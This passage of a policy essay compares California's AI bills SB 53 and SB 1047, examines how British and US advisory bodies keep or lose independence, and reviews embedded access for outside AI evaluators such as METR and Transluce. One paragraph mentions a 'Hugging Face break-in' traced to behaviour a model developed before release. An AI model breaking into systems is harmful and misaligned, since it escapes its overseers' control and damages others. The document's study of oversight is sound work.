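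Wiener already had a new bill, SB 53, before the legislature. It originally contained protections for whistleblowers at AI companies and plans for a public computing cluster. On 9 July, three weeks after the report, he added requirements to publish safety plans and report incidents. Newsom signed the bill on 29 September 2025, a year after his veto. The table compares the group's main recommendations with both bills.

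| Working group's recommendation | SB 53, signed 2025 | SB 1047, vetoed 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Companies should publish their safety practices and test results | Large developers publish a safety framework, and a report with each new model | Publish a redacted safety plan |
| Companies should disclose how they obtained training data | Nothing | Nothing |
| Outsiders should be able to test models, with legal protection for researchers | Large developers disclose how far they used outside evaluators; no audits or legal protection | Yearly outside audits |
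| The law should protect whistleblowers | Protects staff who work on safety risks; large developers need an anonymous channel | Protects employees |
| The state should collect reports of harmful incidents | Report within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | Report within 72 hours |
| The law should combine several measures to decide whom it covers, update them, and not rely on general features of the company | Covers models by computing power; strictest duties depend on revenue above $500 million; yearly review | Covers models by computing power and training cost; regular updates |

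### Did the report change the law?

The documents suggest that the report had some influence on SB 53. Wiener expanded the bill within weeks of the report's publication, citing the report when he did so, and the legislature credited the working group in the bill's opening findings. The governor, who had rejected the previous attempt, signed the bill.

But most of what the law shares with the report was already in SB 1047. Wiener had supported published safety plans, incident reports and whistleblower protection before the group existed. Several large companies had also begun to publish safety frameworks voluntarily, so they would have to change little to comply with a law requiring them. The US Senate removed another obstacle on 1 July, eight days before Wiener expanded his bill, when it voted 99 to 1 against a Republican proposal to stop states from enforcing their own AI laws.

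The most useful evidence comes from points where the experts wanted more than the politicians would accept. The group favoured outside checks on companies' claims and legal protection for outside researchers. Wiener's July version would have required audits from 2030, but legislators removed that requirement before the final vote, and they did not adopt the protection for researchers. The group also warned against using general features of a company to decide whom to regulate, yet the law reserves its strictest duties for companies with high revenue. Newsom accepted a threshold based on computing power, although he had criticised SB 1047 for focusing on size.

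The report therefore probably did more to make a compromise acceptable than to determine its contents. SB 53's largest change from SB 1047 was to drop the duty to prevent catastrophes, the shutdown requirement and the audits, which AI companies had fought. Newsom could present what remained as the result of expert advice he had commissioned, rather than as a retreat from his veto. Li's support for more disclosure carried extra weight because she had opposed SB 1047, and without the report Newsom might have put off a second decision.

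### A governor and a pending bill

California's experts were advising a governor who needed an answer. Newsom had publicly asked for the advice after promising to keep working on the subject, and only he could sign or veto the bill that followed. Wiener could turn recommendations into legal text within weeks because SB 53 was already moving through the legislature, and the legislative calendar required a decision by the autumn. Many leading AI companies are also headquartered in the state, so its law could apply to them directly.

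The UN panel writes for 193 governments, none of which asked it a specific question or has to reply. Guterres can call for a framework but cannot make members negotiate one, and diplomats have no draft text to which they could add the panel's findings. The International AI Safety Report has a similar problem, because it reaches ministers through summits that don't produce bills for them to vote on. Both groups have also agreed not to recommend policies, whereas California's group could propose what a law should contain.

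However, Newsom had probably already decided to regulate in some form when he vetoed a bill and asked experts how to write a better one, as the White House had when it asked its biosecurity board how to review dangerous experiments. California also asked for much less than Guterres did. SB 53 mainly requires companies to disclose what they do, with fines of up to $1 million for a violation, and creates no independent body to inspect their models. A UN report with a named recipient and a draft treaty might still fail, because governments would have to accept outside oversight of an industry that the two leading powers regard as a source of national strength.

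## Rules that keep advisers independent

Governments usually choose their own scientific advisers, decide what to ask them and pay the advisers' staff. Rules can limit the influence this gives governments, but each rule has a drawback, such as keeping a bad adviser or losing a good one. Advisers on AI also depend on AI companies, which hold most of the evidence and can restrict what outsiders publish about it.

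### The dismissal of David Nutt

The Advisory Council on the Misuse of Drugs advises British ministers on the dangers of drugs. Ministers must consult it before they change a drug's legal class, which determines the penalties, but they don't have to follow its advice. In 2008 the council advised leaving cannabis in class C, the lowest, and in February 2009 it recommended moving ecstasy from class A to class B. The government instead moved cannabis to class B and left ecstasy in class A.

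David Nutt, the psychopharmacologist who chaired the council, criticised the government's approach in a July 2009 lecture, which he published that October. He argued that alcohol and tobacco did more harm than cannabis, LSD or ecstasy. On 30 October the home secretary, Alan Johnson, told him to resign. "I cannot have public confusion between scientific advice and policy," Johnson wrote, and he later added that Nutt could not be both an adviser and a campaigner against the government. Nutt replied in *The Times* that he did not know where the line between science and policy was, or which of his remarks had crossed it.

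Johnson had a point, because the public may mistake a chair's opinion for the council's. But Nutt was an academic lecturing on the harm drugs do, the subject the government had appointed him to advise on. Five other council members resigned within two weeks.

In March 2010 the government responded to the dispute by publishing its *Principles of scientific advice to government*. Under the principles, advisers may publish their research and discuss their advice in public, even when it conflicts with policy. They should make clear in what capacity they are speaking and respect ministers' right to consider things other than science. A minister inclined to reject a committee's advice should normally meet its chair first. Neither side should undermine "mutual trust", a requirement that a minister could cite against an outspoken adviser. The ministerial code refers to the principles, but they are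 not law.

Ministers can also keep critics from becoming advisers. In 2019 the criminologist Alex Stevens resigned from the same council in protest at the political vetting of applicants. The government had turned down Niamh Eastwood, the head of a drugs charity, who had criticised its policies on social media. The 2010 principles did little to protect her because they cover people who already advise the government.

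### Whether it matters who appoints

The EPA's Clean Air Scientific Advisory Committee provides unusually good evidence that appointments affect advice. In 2018 the agency disbanded a panel of specialists who were helping the seven-member committee review the limit on fine particles, the soot and dust small enough to reach deep into the lungs. By then the Trump administration had appointed all seven members. In 2019 most of them advised keeping the annual limit at 12 micrograms per cubic metre. The dismissed specialists met on their own, examined the same evidence and recommended a limit between 8 and 10.

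President Biden's EPA appointed a new committee, and in 2022 a majority of its members also favoured 8 to 10. The agency chose 9 in February 2024. The 2022 committee had some newer studies, which may explain part of the change. A campaign group had also hosted the dismissed specialists' meeting. But in 2019 two groups of scientists read the same research and reached different conclusions, so an administration could largely determine the advice by choosing the group.

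An independent body could appoint advisers, or at least produce the shortlist. That would make it harder for a minister to pick allies, but the body would have its own preferences, and voters can't remove it. Ministers may also pay less attention to advisers they didn't choose.

### The EPA's grant rule and two mass dismissals

In October 2017 Scott Pruitt, then head of the EPA, barred scientists who held the agency's research grants from its advisory committees. He argued that people who received its money might not give it independent advice, and said that members of three committees had received $77 million in grants over three years.

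The concern is reasonable in principle, but the rule exempted people who worked for state, local and tribal governments, and it did not bar scientists paid by the companies that the EPA regulates. Most environmental scientists at universities depend on public grants, so the rule excluded many obvious candidates. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, found that the share of academics on the EPA's Science Advisory Board fell by more than 20 percentage points after the change of administration.

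Courts rejected the rule in 2020. In February a federal judge in New York held that the EPA had not given a reasoned explanation for abandoning its previous practice. In March a court in Boston ruled that judges could review the policy, which the government had disputed. The New York judge struck down the ban in April. Less than a week later, in a separate case, a federal appeals court in Washington found that the agency had failed to explain its departure from government-wide ethics rules, under which holding a grant did not automatically disqualify an adviser. The EPA did not appeal the New York ruling, but the ban had already affected two and a half years of appointments.

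In March 2021 Biden's EPA head, Michael Regan, dismissed every member of the Science Advisory Board and the clean air committee, more than 40 people, and invited new applications. In January 2025 the acting head under President Trump, James Payne, dismissed both panels again. Both administrations called this a "reset". The EPA said in 2025 that it was reversing the previous administration's politicisation of the panels, much the same complaint Regan had made.

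A rule against dismissing advisers without good cause would have prevented the 2025 dismissals and protected the 17 vaccine advisers whom the health secretary removed that June. But it would also have stopped Regan from dismissing advisers whom the EPA had appointed while an unlawful rule kept their competitors out. Staggered terms might be a better compromise, because a new administration could replace some members each year but never the whole panel at once.

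After the 2025 dismissals, the EPA said it would seek new members. That July it announced it would close its research office, whose scientists had written the evidence reviews that the clean air committee examined. In November it asked a federal appeals court to strike down the 2024 limit on fine particles, arguing that the previous administration had not done the full review the law requires. If a court strikes down a limit, the older one returns without the agency needing the committee's advice. The duty to consult advisers therefore protects a standard only when the agency changes it through a new rule.

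### Choosing the questions and paying the staff

Unlike the US biosecurity board, Britain's drugs council can take up subjects on its own initiative, a power Parliament gave it in 1971. A panel with this power may spend its time on questions no minister is ready to decide. The government also did not accept the drugs council's advice on ecstasy, despite the council's power to choose subjects.

Part-time advisers rely on staff to find studies and draft reports. Using the regulator's own staff is cheap and gives the panel access to internal documents, but it also lets officials influence what the advisers see. Nutt tried the alternative in 2010, when he founded an independent committee on drugs with money from a private donor. That November it published a well-known ranking that put alcohol as the most harmful drug overall, ahead of heroin and crack cocaine. Ministers could not dismiss the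 committee's members or delay its report, but they had no duty to consult it, and it depended on its donor.

### A duty to explain that courts enforce

Courts can enforce the Clean Air Act's requirement that the EPA explain why it departs from its advisers' recommendations. Companies, states and campaign groups can challenge an air quality standard, and a court can strike it down if the EPA's reasons for departing from the advice are weak.

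In 2006 the clean air committee recommended lowering the annual limit on fine particles from 15 micrograms per cubic metre to 13 or 14. The EPA kept it at 15. In *American Farm Bureau Federation v. EPA* (February 2009), a federal appeals court ruled that the agency had not adequately explained why 15 would protect the public, including children and other vulnerable people. It also faulted the agency's reasons for rejecting the committee's advice on haze. The court sent the standard back to the EPA, which lowered the annual limit to 12 in December 2012.

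The advice probably made a difference here, because it gave the challengers an expert recommendation to compare with the agency's reasons. But the court did not tell the EPA what limit to set, and a new administration had taken over by the time the agency reconsidered. The case also took six years. The court kept the old limit in force in the meantime, since abolishing it would have left people with even less protection.

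A later case limited this duty. In 2008 the EPA set the limit for ozone, the main ingredient of smog, at 75 parts per billion, although its advisers had unanimously recommended 60 to 70. In *Mississippi v. EPA* (2013) the same appeals court upheld the public-health limit. It said the committee had not made clear whether its range reflected a scientific finding or a judgement about how much risk was acceptable. The EPA would have had to answer a scientific finding on scientific grounds, but the law leaves the judgement about risk to the agency. Advisers can therefore make their recommendations harder to overrule by stating their scientific findings separately from their judgements about risk.

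Britain's version of the duty relies on publicity. In 2013 the government banned khat, a plant chewed as a stimulant, against the drugs council's advice. The home secretary, Theresa May, said that other European countries had banned khat and that Britain risked becoming a hub for smuggling it. Her reason was relevant and did not misrepresent the council's findings, but no court had to decide whether it was good enough. The British system is quicker and avoids the lawsuits, but a minister can satisfy it with a poor reason as long as the reason is public.

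### When advisers have ties to industry

Genevieve Pham-Kanter's *Revisiting Financial Conflicts of Interest in FDA Advisory Committees* (2014) is the most detailed study of how advisers' financial interests relate to their votes. It covers 15,739 votes by 1,379 advisers on the FDA's drug committees, on 1,168 questions at 379 meetings between 1997 and 2011. Pham-Kanter compared advisers' declared financial interests with whether they voted in favour of the company whose product was under review, using a statistical model to adjust for other differences.

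The table gives her results as odds ratios. A ratio of 1 means that an adviser was as likely to favour the company as one with no financial ties, and a higher ratio means more likely. The last column illustrates what each ratio would mean if an adviser with no ties had a 50 per cent chance of voting for the company.

| Adviser's financial ties | Odds ratio | p-value | Illustrative chance of a favourable vote |
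|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | – | 50% |
| Only to the company under review | 1.49 | 0.03 | 60% |
| To the company and its competitors | 1.16 | 0.48 | 54% |
| A seat on an advisory board for that company only | 4.97 | 0.005 | 83% |

Advisers with ties to only one company were more likely to vote in its favour. Those who also had ties to its competitors voted much like advisers with no ties, and the small difference could easily be due to chance. One explanation is that an adviser with several clients has less reason to please any one of them, particularly when a new drug would take sales from another client. Companies may also seek out these advisers because they trust their judgement.

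The study cannot prove that the money changed anyone's vote, because a company may invite a doctor onto its advisory board who already believes in its drug. Whether the belief came before the money matters less for choosing a panel than for judging the doctor's honesty, because the panel leans towards the company either way.

Excluding advisers with conflicts of interest might not change many decisions. In 2006 Peter Lurie and colleagues studied 221 FDA meetings from 2001 to 2004. They calculated that removing the conflicted members would have made most votes less favourable to the drug, but would not have changed the majority's position at any meeting. Excluding them could still matter when a committee is narrowly divided over a drug, and Moffitt's study suggests that conflicts may affect how thoroughly a committee examines safety.

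The usual objection to strict conflict-of-interest rules is that companies hire the people who know most about a disease, so excluding them leaves a less capable panel. Consultants studying this for the FDA found some evidence for it in 2007. Advisers who needed waivers for their conflicts tended to have stronger records of expertise than those who did not. Congress limited the number of waivers that year, then lifted the limit in 2012 after complaints that the FDA was struggling to fill its committees.

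The objection is weaker against a rule targeting the ties that matter most. Pham-Kanter's results suggest that the FDA could exclude people who advise only the company under review and keep experts who work for many companies. It could also let an expert with a conflict of interest answer the committee's questions without voting. Publishing advisers' interests, as the EU's AI panel does, excludes nobody, but a reader who sees a declared payment still has to guess whether it affected the advice.

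### Why advisers on AI need the companies' help

Air quality advisers can read published studies that the polluters did not control. Advisers on AI can test a released model, but they usually can't see how a company trained it, how it behaves inside the company or what managers did when something went wrong. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing a finished model could not have caught the behaviour behind the Hugging Face break-in, because that behaviour arose much earlier in development. The risk can also depend on a company's procedures, such as whether it monitors every use of a model. Apollo Research does external testing and wants more access, so it has an interest in the argument, but the break-in did happen during testing, before any release.

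Public panels face the same obstacle, so they rely partly on outside evaluators, as the UN's AI panel did for its brief on the break-in. When companies restrict what those evaluators can publish, they therefore also limit what many advisers to governments can know.

In 2025, OpenAI placed strict limits on what outside assessors could disclose. According to *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025), the company reviewed and approved their publications for confidentiality and accuracy. Sample contract terms treated the output of unreleased models as confidential.

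After the break-in, Anthropic and OpenAI both promised outsiders much deeper access. Anthropic announced on 15 October, in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), that staff of the non-profit research group METR had begun to receive "employee-like access" and that METR would publish its risk assessments. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings but can require redactions.

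A month later, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four groups that would work inside the company: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. The table compares METR's terms at Anthropic with two of the agreements at OpenAI. It draws on Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, and further terms quoted from Apollo Research in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026).

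| Terms | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access | Internal tools, much as Anthropic's own risk assessors have | Six people for four months, with access to selected models and records | Six weeks with a handful of models and selected internal tests |
| What the company can ask to remove | Sensitive information in preset categories | Confidential information, but not a finding just because it is unfavourable | Intellectual property and other non-public information |
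| Other limits | Anthropic decides what belongs in the categories | Nothing from conversations with staff unless OpenAI confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently | No results about models that OpenAI uses only internally |
| Can the evaluator reveal how redactions affected its conclusions? | Yes | Yes | Yes |

These terms are better than those of 2025, mainly because the evaluators can tell readers what is missing. Anthropic's offer appears broader. Transluce says its access at OpenAI is "not comparable" to an employee's, although OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised employee-like access in September.

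NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, who objected that only two of the four groups seemed free to talk to OpenAI's staff and that none could read its internal messages. This is a serious limitation because employees can tell an evaluator where to look. OpenAI replied that assessors could ask to speak to more people, that such work had no standards yet, and that it expected to deepen its relationships with them over time.

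### What the first reports left out

On 5 November, METR published its first assessments under its new access at Anthropic. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with the company that the risk of catastrophe from its July models was low, but thought the models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. Anthropic allowed METR to disagree with it in public, which is some evidence that the arrangement gives METR real independence.

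The evidence behind METR's judgement is harder to examine. METR wrote in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that it could freely share its main conclusions about risk, but that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. METR also described Anthropic's right to redact as covering any non-public information, which sounds broader than the preset categories announced in October.

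Redactions had mattered much less earlier in the year. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* covered AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR found that, apart from exceptions marked in the text, the companies had removed nothing important to its conclusions. The change in subject probably explains much of the difference, because the later work dealt with how a company speeds up its research, and those details are valuable to competitors.

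Anthropic gives a safety reason as well as a commercial one for withholding the details, which could help other developers move faster too. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that nobody can develop safety standards from judgements that outsiders cannot examine. Both concerns are legitimate. Giving the full evidence to a public authority under a duty of secrecy would partly address both, although other scientists still could not check it.

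So far the companies have mostly kept the decision about what to redact for themselves. Transluce's unredacted findings will go to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, and Transluce can take disputes about redactions there. In Britain, a House of Commons committee wrote to Anthropic on 27 November about the redactions in METR's report. A week later, White (2026), the head of Anthropic's British and Irish business, refused to supply the full report or the missing information, but accepted that this "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work".

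### Who chooses the tests and who pays

Companies also influence what evaluators investigate. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in September OpenAI published four areas for outside assessors to examine and seven principles for their work. One principle gives the company time to fix a problem before an assessor publishes it. That makes sense for a security flaw that criminals could use, but it also lets the company announce the problem and the solution together. METR has more freedom under its agreement with OpenAI. According to the terms Mowshowitz quotes, OpenAI selected the training run METR will study, but METR can set its own priorities within that run.

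Payment is the most familiar conflict of interest, and evaluators handle it in different ways. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* states that the group accepts no compensation for its risk assessments, although companies supply access and free use of their models. Transluce also takes no payment for its pilot, but OpenAI covers the computing costs. *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Anthropic is paying the consulting firm Accenture to evaluate it, though Anthropic acknowledges that pooled or government funding would be better. OpenAI offered to pay all its outside assessors in 2025 and said that payment never depended on the results.

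An evaluator that refuses payment still depends on the company for access. It also has to find donors, which limits how many groups can do the work. Goodfire, which studies the inner workings of models, has a different potential conflict of interest. Mowshowitz cites a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire declined. Goodfire's findings will go mainly to OpenAI's researchers, so Mowshowitz compares its arrangement with OpenAI to contract work.

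Public funding could make evaluators less dependent on companies and donors, but it would not by itself give them the right to enter a company or publish what they find there. Anthropic aims to propose by 15 December 2026 how governments could support evaluators' funding, access and independence, according to EconoTimes.
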